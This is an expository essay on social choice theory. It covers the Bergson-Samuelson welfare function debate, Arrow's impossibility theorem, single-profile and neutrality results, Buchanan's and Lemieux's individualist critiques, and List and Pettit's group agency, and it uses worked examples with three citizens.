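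An evaluator can create a dictator. Samuelson's complete egotist might write W = u₁ and count only Ana. Arrow let people's orderings include their values, so Ana's ordering could also contain her views about what is fair to Ben and Cy. If the society made her its permanent evaluator, and the function always restated her overall ordering, whatever it was, she would be a dictator in Arrow's sense. An evaluator is distinct from a dictator when the evaluator's ethics are fixed independently of any member's ordering, as they are when somebody adopts the sum or the minimum and sticks to it.

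### One profile or many

Arrow claimed in *Social Choice and Individual Values* that Bergson's function had the same mathematical form as his own aggregation rule. He concluded from the impossibility theorem that "we cannot construct a Bergson social welfare function".

Little replied in 1952 that welfare economics takes people's tastes as given. If tastes change, the evaluator may want a new ranking, but it needn't bear any particular relation to the old one. Samuelson developed the same reply in *Arrow's Mathematical Politics* (1967). Of the 2,197 possible profiles, he wrote, Bergson needs one, and "it could be any one, but it is only one". Arrow's proof compares what a rule does at several profiles, so Samuelson thought it couldn't affect a function defined for a single profile. He left the theorem to political theory, where a constitution has to work for whatever preferences voters have.

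In 1977, Sen objected that if the profile could be any one of the 2,197, Samuelson was promising a function for each of them. If Cy changes his mind, for example, the evaluator can write a function for the new profile. A list pairing each possible profile with its function is an aggregation rule. Arrow made the same point in 1983, arguing that Samuelson wanted any society to have a social welfare function, so looking at many societies at once was no great departure from his programme.

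The list contains no contradiction, as long as the evaluator is free to fill in each entry separately, but it may break the independence condition. If people in two societies feel differently about the ban, the evaluator might rank release above delay in one society and below it in the other, even though each person ranks those two policies the same way in both. According to Fleurbaey and Mongin, the real disagreement was over whether the evaluator is allowed to do this, and they call the argument over the number of profiles "a red herring".

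### Neutrality

Samuelson's opponents took him at his word, though, and set out to prove an impossibility for a single profile. Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng published such a theorem in 1976, and Robert Parks independently published another the same year. Parks concluded that "the Bergson function must make interpersonal comparisons or be dictatorial".

To work with one profile, they had to replace two of Arrow's conditions. Instead of allowing all profiles, they assumed that the actual society is varied enough that, for every way its members could rank three options, there are three social states they do rank that way. Independence relates one profile to another, so it has no force when there is only one. They replaced it with neutrality, which requires the social ranking to treat two pairs alike if each person ranks x against y the same way he or she ranks z against w. Under neutrality,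 the evaluator may consider only who is for a change and who is against it, not what the change is or how much anyone stands to gain or lose.

Fleurbaey and Mongin use a diagram, based on one of Samuelson's, to show how quickly this leads to a dictator when there are two people. Leaving Cy out again, we can plot Ana's utility on the horizontal axis and Ben's on the vertical, and imagine there is a policy at every point. Delay is at (6, 5).

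1. By the Pareto principle, every point above and to the right of delay ranks higher than delay. Every point below and to the left ranks lower, including the ban at (1, 4).
2. The points below and to the right are policies that Ana prefers to delay and Ben likes less. Release is one of them, at (10, 1), and a milder form of release might be at (11, 2). Ana is for and Ben is against in every case, so by neutrality all these policies must stand in the same relation to delay.
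3. They can't all tie with it. If release and mild release both tied with delay, they would tie with each other, but Ana and Ben both prefer mild release. So all the policies in this region rank above delay, or all of them rank below it.
4. Suppose they rank above. Now take a policy above and to the left of delay, say at (5, 9), which Ben prefers to delay and Ana doesn't. Here Ana favours delay and Ben opposes it. Neutrality requires the same result as before, when Ana was for and Ben was against, so delay ranks above the policy at (5, 9).

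Ana therefore wins every disagreement with Ben about delay and, by neutrality, all their other disagreements. If the policies in the third step rank below delay, Ben wins instead. Either way, one of them is a dictator for this profile, which is weaker than Arrow's dictatorship but no more attractive. The diagram assumes that utilities can represent all the options, which a rigorous proof would have to justify.

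In his 1977 reply, Samuelson challenged the assumption of neutrality, not the proof. If one person has 100 chocolates and another has none, most of us would think it better to take at least one from the first person and give it to the second. Neutrality then implies that it is better still to give the second person all 100. The first person opposes both transfers and the second favours both, so if the small transfer is an improvement, the complete one must be too. Samuelson wrote that one "need not be a doctrinaire egalitarian to be speechless at this requirement".

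David Mayston had made the same objection three years earlier with a grimmer example. Suppose Ben is starving and Ana could save him for £1. An evaluator who approves of her saving him has ranked a state that Ben prefers above one that Ana prefers. By neutrality, the evaluator must also approve of letting Ana starve so that Ben can have an extra £1, because Ben prefers that and Ana doesn't.

After these examples it is hard to see why any evaluator would accept neutrality. Kemp and Ng had called their conditions reasonable in 1976. The next year they wrote that they were not claiming neutrality was reasonable or unreasonable, only that it expressed the requirement that nothing but individual orderings should count. This was a better argument against Bergson and Samuelson, who did want a function that used only people's orderings. If neutrality followed from that, they had accepted it without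 noticing, however much they disliked the consequences.

Fleurbaey and Mongin argue that this conclusion does not follow. In Parks's version, the mistake is to require a single W that gives the same ranking however we relabel anyone's utilities. The sum of utilities fails this requirement, since doubling Ben's utility labels can change which policy ranks first. So does every other formula that weighs one person's gain against another's loss, which leaves only formulas that follow one person's ordering. But Samuelson had said in 1947 that W must change along with the labels, so his function never had to meet Parks's requirement.

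Kemp and Ng offered their own proof in 1982, but they had to assume independence as a separate premise. They defended it as "extremely reasonable", so they were again arguing about what an evaluator ought to accept.

Orderings also contain more information than neutrality lets an evaluator use. Mayston had an example with four options:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | p | q | r | s |
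| Ben | r | s | p | q |

Suppose Ana prefers p to s, Ben prefers s to p, and the evaluator judges p and s equally good. Ana and Ben both prefer r to s and p to q, so r ranks above s and p ranks above q. Since p and s tie, r must rank above q. But Ana prefers q to r and Ben prefers r to q, the same division as over p and s, so neutrality would require q and r to tie.

Mayston saw nothing wrong with ranking r above q. In Ana's ordering, q and r both lie between p and s, so she has less at stake in the choice between q and r than in the choice between p and s. Ben has more at stake between q and r, because s and p both lie between r and q in his ordering. It is therefore reasonable that Ben should do better over q and r than he did over p and s. This inference uses only their orderings and compares each person's differences only with each other, so it is safer than counting the steps between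 options and comparing the counts of different people.

### Who won

For about thirty years, most economists who followed the dispute thought that Samuelson had lost. Mongin was one of them, and wrote that Samuelson had made "a blunt logical mistake" by insisting that his function did not compare utilities while denying that it satisfied neutrality. By 2005 he had changed his mind. Fleurbaey and Mongin conclude that neither Arrow's theorem nor the single-profile theorems show that a social welfare function must compare utilities or have a dictator.

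Fleurbaey and Mongin separate two requirements within independence. First, the ranking must not depend on comparisons between different people's utilities. Second, the ranking of x and y must depend only on the utilities people get from x and y. Dropping either requirement avoids dictatorship. Sen and his followers dropped the first, which allows ranking by the sum of utilities or by the lowest utility. Samuelson could keep the first and drop the second. Fleurbaey and Mongin say there is, on the face of it, no reason to prefer one choice to the other.

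One can accept Arrow's defence of independence, that a taste for wine gives nobody a claim to extra bread once the wine is gone, and still not know how to rank two allocations that both contain wine, or whether the evaluator may consult people's opinions of other bundles when ranking them. Arrow himself had softened his position by 1967, when he wrote that "the austerity imposed by this condition is stricter than desirable". In 1983 he agreed that social welfare functions without a dictator exist, and that rumours to the contrary were "quite confused".

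Fleurbaey and Mongin still criticize Samuelson harshly. He kept returning to the number of profiles, which was beside the point. He ridiculed neutrality when Kemp and Ng assumed it but praised independence when Arrow did, although Arrow's proof uses independence to reach something very close to neutrality. He thought the difference was one of subject, because Arrow's conditions were plausible in politics but out of place in economics. But the economist Robert Pollak pointed out in 1979 that neutrality is no better in politics. If seven jurors out of twelve can elect a foreman over the others' opposition, neutrality would let the same seven convict the defendant.

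Samuelson also chose unhelpful examples. His chocolates example, and a 1987 one about dividing apples, each involve a single good that everybody wants more of. With one good there is only one possible profile of self-interested preferences, so a function that uses only orderings satisfies independence automatically. To win the argument, he needed an example with at least two goods. He had sketched one in 1977, thirty years after *Foundations*, but he didn't explain which of his opponents' conditions it broke, and few readers saw why it mattered.

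The founders were also vague about whether they compared people at all. Samuelson wrote in one passage of *Foundations* that relabelling utilities must leave every social decision unchanged, and in another that without "interpersonal comparisons of utility" nobody could say which efficient state is best. Bergson explained in 1954 that he objected only to the claim that people could be compared "without the introduction of ethical premisses". Fleurbaey and Mongin think the two positions fit together if the comparisons are of people's wealth or bundles of goods, not their utilities. This reading is generous, but it makes sense of what both men wrote.

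### Giving the function some content

This social welfare function is logically possible, but Fleurbaey and Mongin say that it was useless for policy decisions, because Bergson and Samuelson required it to satisfy the Pareto principle and left the rest of its shape open.

Bergson and Samuelson did derive results from the social welfare function. Suppose that Ana would give up two loaves of bread for a bottle of wine, and Ben would sell a bottle for one loaf. Both would gain by trading at a price in between. So if a function satisfies the Pareto principle, then in the state it ranks best, everyone who has some of both goods must be willing to exchange them at the same rate. But Oskar Lange showed in 1942 that one can derive such conditions without a social welfare function, by making one person as well off as possible while holding everyone else's utility fixed. As Mongin notes, this also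 means that Arrow's criticism doesn't apply to the results. The function is then needed only for choosing among the efficient states, some better for Ana and some better for Ben, and Bergson and Samuelson did not say how to make that choice.

In 1978, Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler supplied an ethical criterion that a Bergson-Samuelson function could use. They called an allocation egalitarian-equivalent if there is a single bundle of goods that each person finds as good as his own share. People may hold different things, but each is as well off, by his own standards, as if everyone had received that bundle. Fleurbaey and Mongin turn this idea into a complete social welfare function, which they present as a worked-out example related to Samuelson's 1977 sketch.

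The evaluator picks a reference bundle, Ω, and finds, for each person, the largest fraction or multiple λ of Ω that the person considers no better than his own share. An allocation's score is the lowest λ anyone gets, and allocations with higher scores rank higher. Multiplying every score by the amount of one good in Ω expresses the scores in units of that good without changing the ranking.

Suppose Ana and Ben share six loaves of bread and six bottles of wine, and the reference bundle contains loaves and bottles in equal numbers. Ana's preferences over x loaves and y bottles fit the formula √(xy). If she gets four loaves and one bottle, the formula gives √4 = 2. It also gives 2 for two loaves and two bottles, so she finds the two bundles equally good and her score is 2. Ben cares only about the total number of loaves and bottles he gets. If he gets the other two loaves and five bottles,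 he has seven items, which he finds as good as 3.5 loaves and 3.5 bottles, so his score is 3.5. The allocation gets the lower of the two scores, 2.

The number 2 is a quantity of bread and wine. If we described Ana's preferences by xy instead of √(xy), the formula would give 4 for both bundles, and she would still be indifferent between them. Relabelling her utilities or Ben's can't change a score, and the evaluator never has to ask whether Ana enjoys her share more than Ben enjoys his.

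The table compares this allocation with two others. The last column repeats the exercise with a reference bundle that has nine loaves for every bottle. All scores are in loaves.

| Allocation | Ana's share | Ben's share | Score with equal reference | Score with nine-to-one reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3 loaves, 3 bottles | 3 loaves, 3 bottles | 3 | 5.4 |
| More wine for Ben | 4 loaves, 1 bottle | 2 loaves, 5 bottles | 2 | 6 |
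| More wine for Ana | 3 loaves, 4 bottles | 3 loaves, 2 bottles | 2.5 | 4.5 |

With the equal reference, the function ranks equal shares first. It satisfies the Pareto principle, because if both people prefer one allocation to another, both scores are higher there, and so is the lowest. Neither person is a dictator, because the function ranks equal shares first even though Ben would rather have two loaves and five bottles and Ana would rather have three loaves and four bottles. It also treats people alike, in the sense that if Ana and Ben swapped both their tastes and their shares, the scores would stay the same.

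It does break independence. Suppose Ana's tastes change so that a loaf is now worth two bottles to her. She still prefers three loaves and four bottles to four loaves and one bottle, and Ben's tastes haven't changed, so both rank the last two allocations as before. But four loaves and one bottle are now as good to Ana as three loaves and three bottles, so "more wine for Ben" rises to 3 and overtakes "more wine for Ana", which stays at 2.5. The social ranking of the two allocations has changed because Ana changed her mind about bundles she gets in neither.

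That seems a sensible reason for a change. Ana has come to care more about bread, so an allocation that gives her most of the bread is now less of a hardship for her. This could be seen as a disguised comparison of well-being, and Pazner and Schmeidler first described their criterion as using "a particular method of interpersonal comparisons". Pazner corrected this the following year, because relabelling anyone's utilities leaves the ranking unchanged. Both descriptions are partly right. An evaluator using the function does judge who is worse off, but by what each person's share is worth to that person in bread and wine, which the evaluator can find out by asking.

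The evaluator may have to ask rather a lot. Fleurbaey, Suzumura and Tadenuma (2002), in *Arrovian Aggregation in Economic Environments*, worked out how much one must know about people's preferences to rank every possible division of goods, whatever the totals. They allowed the ranking of two allocations to depend on progressively more information, and in each case asked what sort of rule could satisfy the Pareto principle:

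| What the evaluator may use, besides each person's ranking of the two shares | Result |
|---|---|
| The rate at which each person would exchange goods at the margin | Always a dictator |
| Which bundles each person finds as good as the share, among bundles no larger than the available totals | Always a dictator |
| Which bundles each person finds as good as the share, within any fixed distance of it | A dictator is avoidable, but people can't all count alike |
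| Where each person's indifference curve crosses a line of reference bundles | Everyone can count alike |

The first result is a little surprising, since economists usually study exchange rates at the margin, which market prices reveal. The rules that treat people alike require information about how people rank bundles far from any that are available. Even in the small example, scoring Ana's equal share against the nine-to-one reference requires knowing that she finds it as good as nine loaves and one bottle, although only six loaves are available. People can answer such hypothetical questions, though probably not very reliably.

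Somebody also has to choose the reference bundle, and the last column of the table shows that this choice can change the ranking. With nine loaves to every bottle, "more wine for Ben" comes first and equal shares drop to second. Ana dislikes bundles that are nearly all bread, so she would need nine loaves and one bottle to be as well off as she is with her equal share. Ben doesn't mind them, so he would need only 5.4 loaves and 0.6 of a bottle. By this measure, Ben is worse off than Ana when they have equal shares.

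Ranking allocations by their lowest score is another choice. When Arrow completed Samuelson's example in 1983, he added the scores instead. With the nine-to-one reference, the sum would be highest for "more wine for Ana", at about 14.9 loaves, against 14.4 for equal shares and 12.3 for "more wine for Ben". So any of the three allocations can rank first, even though no one compares utilities and Ana's and Ben's preferences stay the same.

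Fleurbaey and colleagues leave the reference bundle open but say that the choice "need not be arbitrary". One of their suggestions is the total of everything available, which here is six loaves and six bottles. This choice is attractive if the evaluator ranks allocations by their lowest score. Equal shares give each of two people a λ of one half, so the top-ranked allocation can't leave either person with something he or she likes less than an equal share. An evaluator who thinks Ben has earned more than half by baking the bread will not want that guarantee, and no fact about anyone's preferences would show that the evaluator is mistaken.

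If a good harvest raised the total amount of bread to 54 loaves while the wine stayed at six bottles, the reference would move to nine loaves per bottle. "More wine for Ben" would then go from last to first among the three original allocations, even though neither Ana's and Ben's tastes nor the bread and wine they get in each allocation would have changed.

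## Buchanan and Lemieux: society has no preferences

James Buchanan, an American economist who won the Nobel Prize in 1986, thought that a society has no aims of its own, so no social ranking can be right or wrong. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued similarly in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that, in the words of The New York Review of Books, "there are only individuals and their choices". The economist Pierre Lemieux later combined this idea with Arrow's theorem to attack the phrase "we as a society".

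### Only individuals have ends

Buchanan first made the point in 1949, in a paper on public finance. Most economists writing about taxes in English at the time assumed that the government pursued the public interest. According to the Fraser Institute's *The “Organismic” versus the Individualistic Conception of Collective Choice* (2023), Buchanan called this view "organismic" because it treats a group as if it were a living thing with a brain. In his view, only individuals choose, gain or lose. If two neighbours both want the road repaired, the neighbourhood is not a third party that also wants it.

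Buchanan (1954), in *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, used this point against Arrow. If only individuals have ends, he wrote, "no question of social or collective rationality may be raised". If a society were instead a being with ends of its own, it might be rational or irrational, but only by the standard of those ends, and what Ana, Ben and Cy want would be irrelevant. Arrow took his orderings from individuals and then required the result to be as consistent as one person's. Buchanan thought this mixed the two views. Philosophers call this a category mistake, because it applies a property to the kind of thing that can't have it.

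The argument is strong when applied to cycles. If Cy alone preferred release to delay, delay to a ban and a ban to release, we would think he hadn't made up his mind. When majorities of Ana, Ben and Cy produce the same cycle, each of them has a clear ranking, but the rankings differ. Buchanan saw voting and markets as ways for such people to deal with each other, and both rest on an individualism that "presumes no social utility", a phrase quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017).

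Buchanan also thought that an inconsistent majority could be better than a consistent one. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cy divide 100 by majority vote each year, and each new majority overturns the last one, so that over three years everyone gets 55 once, 45 once and nothing once, for a total of 100. If Ana and Ben instead agree to always split the money evenly between themselves, the majority is consistent, but after three years they have 150 each and Cy has nothing. Buchanan considered majority rule acceptable in a free society because majorities change and the losers can hope to win next time.

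But a cycle doesn't guarantee that people take turns. Whoever sets the agenda could stop the voting every year at a split that leaves Cy out. Buchanan's later co-author, Gordon Tullock, argued in *The General Irrelevance of the General Impossibility Theorem* (1967) and a 1981 article that political institutions keep cycles rare. Assemblies seldom vote again on the same question, and legislators hold coalitions together by trading votes on different bills. The low rate of cycles in real elections fits Tullock's view, but it weakens Buchanan's defence of them. If cycles are rare, they can't do much to protect minorities, and a coalition held together by traded votes may be the kind of majority Buchanan feared. Majorities may still change because people change their minds or new issues come up, but that is compatible with a consistent ranking at any given time.

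### Arrow's reply

Arrow answered Buchanan in the 1963 edition of *Social Choice and Individual Values*. He denied that collective rationality was merely "an illegitimate transfer from the individual to society". He wanted "the independence of the final choice from the path to it". When Ana, Ben and Cy vote in rounds, the order of the rounds decides the winner, though none of them would call that order a reason to choose a policy. Arrow also worried that a society without a consistent way to choose might keep its existing policy because people couldn't agree on a new one, even if hardly anyone wanted the old one.

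This is a good answer to the charge of a category mistake. We expect a kitchen scale to show the same total whichever apple goes on first, without thinking that the scale has a mind. We can likewise expect a voting procedure to give the same result regardless of order without thinking that it has one.

However, it does not justify everything Arrow required. Charles Plott showed in 1973 that a procedure can be independent of the path without producing a transitive ordering. Sen's rule, which treats every disputed pair as equal, is an example. If we use it to eliminate options in rounds, the order of the rounds doesn't change the result. But for Ana, Ben and Cy it eliminates nothing, so all three policies remain.

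Giving up consistency altogether does not help much either. Sen (1999) reports in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, that he had proved a result just like Arrow's without requiring social choices to be consistent with one another. The other conditions, restated to apply directly to choices, are enough to cause the conflict. Buchanan's objection therefore removes one of Arrow's assumptions but not the impossibility. He could still reply that he had never wanted a rule for combining preferences into a social choice. If everyone had agreed beforehand on the order of voting, the result would need no further justification, even if it depended on that order.

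### Agreement instead of a ranking

Buchanan and Tullock worked out this idea in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). Its fourth chapter, "Individual Rationality in Social Choice", describes a group decision as the outcome of combining people's separate choices under a rule they have agreed on. They saw no reason to expect a series of such outcomes to be orderly, or to think it would be better if they were. They allowed that a social scientist could postulate goals for a group and call its actions rational if they served those goals. They thought this might be useful when the members shared the goals and a way of settling conflicts between them, but of little use when different people wanted different things from politics.

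Their example was the claim that a society demands more public services as its national income rises. One person with a higher income and the same tax bill will probably want more police, but it doesn't follow that a town will hire more when national income rises. If all the extra income goes to Cy, Ana and Ben may want the same number of police as before and can outvote him. To predict what the town will do, we need to know what each person wants and how the town decides.

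The same approach gives a way to judge decisions without a social scale. In 1896 the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell proposed that a parliament should vote on each item of spending together with the taxes to pay for it, and pass it only with nearly unanimous support. Buchanan translated Wicksell's essay into English. Suppose a flood wall costs 90, and Ana would pay at most 60 for it, Ben 40 and Cy 10. If they share the cost equally, Cy pays 30 for something worth 10 to him and votes against it. But if Ana pays 50, Ben 32 and Cy 8, all three gain and can vote for it.

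If the wall cost 114, no division of the cost could win everyone's consent, because the three of them together would pay at most 110. A majority could still approve it. With equal shares of 38, Ana would gain 22, Ben would gain 2 and Cy would lose 28. A unanimity rule would block the wall without anyone having to compare Ana's happiness with Cy's, since each person needs to know only what the wall is worth to him or her.

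People have reasons to conceal what the wall is worth to them. Cy might claim that it is worthless to him and hold out until Ana pays him to agree. If everyone does this, they may never build a wall that all of them want. As Econlib's *James M. Buchanan* notes, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) accepted that strict unanimity is unworkable in practice. They kept unanimity as the test for the constitution and let people agree unanimously to use less demanding rules for ordinary decisions.

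They described this as a choice between two kinds of cost. A person expects to lose something when others make decisions without his consent, and this external cost falls as the rule requires more people to agree. The cost of reaching a decision rises at the same time, slowly at first and then steeply as each remaining member gains the power to hold out. Each person looks for the rule that makes the sum as small as possible. Here are some made-up figures for one member of a group of five:

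| Members who must agree | External cost | Cost of deciding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 25 | 3 | 28 |
| 3 | 14 | 7 | 21 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

This person would require four votes out of five. For minor matters, where being left out does only a tenth as much harm, the lowest total is 4, and the person would let any one member decide. Simple majority is not the best rule in either case, and Buchanan and Tullock gave it no special status.

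People with different interests would want different rules if they were choosing them for a particular decision. Buchanan and Tullock thought such people could agree on a constitution because it would last for a long time. Nobody knows whether he will be in the majority or the minority on future questions, so each person has a reason to choose a rule that works reasonably well for either side.

### The status quo

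Unanimity gives an advantage to anyone who likes things as they are. Suppose Ben's factory has always dumped waste in the river where Ana and Cy get their water. Under unanimity, they have to pay him to stop. If the river had been clean at the start, Ben would have to pay them for permission to pollute it. Both deals could win unanimous support, but who pays depends entirely on the starting point. This objection becomes very serious when the starting point is worse, as in a slave society, where unanimity would let the slaveholders veto abolition unless someone compensated them.

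The political scientist Douglas Rae showed in 1969 that even a person who cares only about getting her own way may prefer majority rule. Suppose that each of three people is equally likely to favour or oppose any proposal, and that their views are independent. Under majority rule, Ana loses only when both of the others disagree with her, which happens a quarter of the time. Under unanimity, nobody can impose a change on her, but three-eighths of the time she wants a change and at least one of the others blocks it. Unanimity is better for her only if she thinks an unwanted change is more than twice as bad as a blocked one. Buchanan and Tullock count the harm she suffers from other people's actions as an external cost, but they count the harm from other people's refusal to act at most as a bargaining cost.

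Buchanan said that any change has to start from the existing distribution of rights, though he did not claim that this distribution was just. He also said that someone who wants to override other people's objections is claiming to know better than they do. "We cannot claim to play as God", he wrote in 1975, as quoted by the Fraser Institute. That is a fair warning to an official who wants to rearrange society according to his own ethics. But if Ana and Cy have no money to offer Ben, a theorist who insists on unanimity has in effect decided that the river stays dirty.

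Requiring consent is itself a value judgement. The Fraser Institute attributes Buchanan's view to his belief that all people are moral equals and that nobody's preferences should get a special advantage. Many people share that belief, but it is an ethical one, and applying it by giving everyone a veto over change is a further judgement. Buchanan used these judgements to assess rules, as Bergson's evaluator used others to assess social states.

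Agreement on general rules can also fail. In a 2014 essay for Econlib, Lemieux imagines a misanthrope who plans to kill himself, wants everyone else to die with him, and so would veto even a project to intercept asteroids on course for Earth. Lemieux notes that theorists avoid such cases by imagining an original position, in which people choose rules while uncertain about their own future. But nobody can collect votes in an imaginary position, so theorists have to work out what people would agree to, which brings them close to being evaluators themselves.

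### Lemieux's argument against "we"

Lemieux's essay is about the political "we". His examples include Barack Obama saying that "we're going to have to make some choices as a society" about surveillance, and the economist Jonathan Gruber saying that "we've decided as a society" to limit what people with health insurance pay out of pocket. Lemieux accepts a collective "we" from Ford employees who say they make great cars, because they belong to a group by contract. A whole society is different, in his view, because its members want different things and never joined it by contract.

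His argument has three steps:

1. A society is not a big individual and has no mind, so it doesn't have preferences as a person does.
2. No acceptable rule turns every possible profile into a consistent social ordering.
3. So when someone states a social preference, it is the speaker's own. A social welfare function belongs to "whoever writes down, or imagines, the preferences of 'society'".

Lemieux states the conclusion about ownership while discussing the indifference curves that economists draw for whole countries. He then presents Arrow's theorem as a more general way to reach a similar conclusion. The theorem supports the second step, but the other two need separate arguments.

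### Groups without minds

Few economists, if any, think that societies have minds, and Arrow certainly didn't. In a 1974 passage that appears in Cafe Hayek's *Arrow on Collective Rationality* (2010), he called the social good "an abstraction of some kind from the individual values of the members". A society without a mind might still have a ranking if its members had agreed on how to produce one. A football league's table ranks its clubs in this way, because the clubs agreed before the season how many points to give for a win.

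The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit go further in *Group Agency* (2011), arguing that some groups have beliefs and aims that are not simply those of their members. Their main evidence is a problem called the discursive dilemma, which grew out of work on courts by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages for breaking a contract. The law makes the defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

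| | Valid contract? | Broken? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent. But if the court takes a majority vote on every question, it will hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it and that the defendant isn't liable, which contradicts the law. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered rules that treat all members alike, accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, and settle every question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. When the questions are connected as they are here, no such rule always gives complete and consistent answers.

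A court can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and drawing the conclusion from them. In this case it finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think the defendant isn't. The verdict still depends entirely on what the judges think. List and Pettit see no reason to deny that a group is an agent if it keeps track of its past commitments, corrects contradictions between them and acts on the result. They don't need to suppose that the group has experiences or exists apart from its members.

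Buchanan and Tullock could accept almost all of this. They described every group decision as the result of putting individuals' separate opinions through an agreed rule, and the court's verdict fits that description. They would object only to calling the court a chooser, and that objection seems partly about wording. Somebody also had to decide which procedure the court would use, and if the judges vote on the conclusion instead, the defendant isn't liable.

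Group agency therefore gives us more reason to treat courts, companies and governments as agents than to treat society as one. A government has procedures for committing itself and can notice when a new law contradicts an old one. The people of a country, considered apart from its institutions, can't do either as a group. If a parliament votes for delay, we can say that the state has decided to delay. But saying that society prefers delay makes a claim about its members, including those who voted for the losing side or couldn't vote at all.

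### "Inconsistent or dictatorial"

Lemieux concludes from Arrow's theorem that the political "we" is "either inconsistent or dictatorial". He supposes that a social welfare function gives everyone's utility function equal weight. Since people rank the options by different criteria, he says, the result will contain inconsistencies that someone will have to resolve. That person's preferences will then count for more than other people's, which contradicts the assumption of equal weights.

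The sketch leaves out independence, and without that condition the conclusion is false. The Borda rule counts everyone equally and never cycles, and neither does adding up utilities, which also counts everyone equally, if we allow comparisons between people. Both methods are open to objection, but neither is inconsistent or dictatorial. The theorem also concerns rules that work for every profile of preferences, so it can't show that a particular society is inconsistent. If Ana, Ben and Cy all preferred delay, the majority ranking would put delay first without anyone imposing on anyone else.

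Lemieux knows that similar preferences prevent cycles, and he allows that Tullock may be right about how rare cycles are. He answers that "when a cycle is possible, an arbitrary or random majority wins". That is true when there is a cycle, because some other majority would have overturned the winner. When there isn't one, the possibility of a cycle under different preferences doesn't make the actual majority arbitrary. Cy may still feel that Ana and Ben are forcing a policy on him, and he may be right. But that is a complaint about majority rule, and it would be equally valid if the majority's ranking were consistent.

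Sen rejects the idea that social judgements must be arbitrary or despotic, largely because voting is the wrong model for many of them. People who don't vote still have interests, and ballots contain no information about who is worse off. To judge whether poverty has become worse, one would look at how people live. Arrow's theorem applies to methods that exclude such information. Economists still use social welfare functions in work on climate change, taxation and growth, as a later Econlib essay points out in reply to a critic who thought that Arrow and Buchanan had "buried" them. Their popularity shows that few economists think the theorem forbids them, but not that the functions express anybody's preferences except the economist's.

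### Whose ranking is it?

Even if Lemieux were right that no acceptable rule exists, someone who states a social preference would not necessarily be stating their own. Arrow's dictator is a member of the society, whereas the speaker may be an economist from another country whose preferences never enter the rule. If society has no ranking, the statement is false or unclear, but that doesn't make it a statement of the speaker's preferences, just as a newspaper that misreports an election result isn't thereby stating its own political preferences.

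People can also report social rankings that they dislike. Suppose Cy, who wants a ban, counts the votes and announces that delay won by two to one. The announcement doesn't express his preference between the two policies. At most, his values are reflected in the decision to count each person once and ignore how much they care.

This suggests the premise that Lemieux's argument needs, which is that somebody has to choose how to combine people's preferences, and the preferences alone don't determine that choice. The premise is plausible, and Bergson and Samuelson had accepted it from the start. But given this premise, the argument doesn't need Arrow's theorem. Even if some rule satisfied all four of his conditions, a person would still have to decide that those were the right conditions.

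The premise also supports a weaker conclusion than Lemieux's, namely that every social ranking depends on somebody's value judgements, though not necessarily the speaker's. A civil servant may apply weights that a minister chose or a parliament voted for, and still disagree with those weights.

People with quite different values would sometimes give the same answer. In Sen's example, we can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even though we can't measure anyone's utility precisely. The same reasoning works for Ana, Ben and Cy if we treat their utilities as real quantities. Moving from the ban to release gives Ana 9 and takes 3 from Ben and 1 from Cy. If nobody's utility counts for more than twice as much as anyone else's, the worst case for release gives Ana a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 2. Even then, her weighted gain of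 9 exceeds their weighted loss of 8. Everyone who accepts that limit must rank release above the ban, though they can still disagree about release and delay. An evaluator who rejects the limit and gives Ben and Cy three times Ana's weight will put the ban first. So the limit is itself a value judgement, but many people could share it.

Sen thinks people can come to share such judgements by discussing them. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, he follows John Rawls in treating democracy as "public reasoning", with voting as only one part of it. In his Nobel lecture, he is cautious about how much discussion can achieve. When selfish people divide a cake by majority vote, their decisions will still tend to cycle. But nearly everyone may be outraged when a government fails to prevent a famine, and parties that have to bargain and appeal to ideas of fairness can reach more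 consistent decisions than purely selfish voters.

Buchanan agreed about the value of discussion. In 1954 he wrote that government by discussion implies that "individual values can and do change in the process of decision-making". This was one of his reasons for rejecting a fixed social ranking, which would treat as settled what people were still working out. For Buchanan, a value that everyone comes to share is still held by each individual, and society has no further preference of its own. Sen hardly needs society to have one. When we say that the Dutch like cycling, we mean that most Dutch people do, and "Society thinks famine is intolerable" can be true in the same way.

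Lemieux would probably answer that a view most people hold still isn't everyone's, and that a politician who says "we" is hiding the people who disagree. He is right to object when the speaker hasn't checked whether people agree. Even real agreement about famine does little to settle whether Ben should count for two or three times as much as Ana, and a social welfare function needs a number. Sen also disliked functions used without explaining where they come from. According to an essay from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, he opened *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) by comparing optimisation exercises of that kind to "singing romantic songs about an abstract motherland".

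To defend the claim that society prefers delay, someone would have to show that nearly all its members prefer it or accept the rule that ranks it first. A vote or a survey could provide evidence of either. Showing that the formula uses the members' utilities isn't enough, since other formulas use the same utilities and rank a different policy first. Lemieux would have to show that members of a diverse society can't share a rule of this kind, and Arrow's theorem doesn't show that. Buchanan's theory of constitutions counts against Lemieux here, since it depends on people with different interests being able to agree on rules. If Ana, Ben and Cy already know how much each policy would give them, Ana has reason to insist on the sum, Ben on the minimum and Cy on the weights that favour a ban. They would agree more easily if none of them knew yet whose place they would occupy.

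## Harsanyi: what an impartial person would prefer

The economist John Harsanyi asked which policy a person would choose without knowing whose place he would occupy. He did not think that a society has preferences of its own. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), he wrote that on Bergson's approach "everybody will have a social welfare function of his own". He used "social" preferences to mean one individual's judgements about social welfare. But he expected people who set aside their own position to judge alike. A function representing those judgements would therefore express what anyone would prefer if impartial, rather than the preferences of a particular person.

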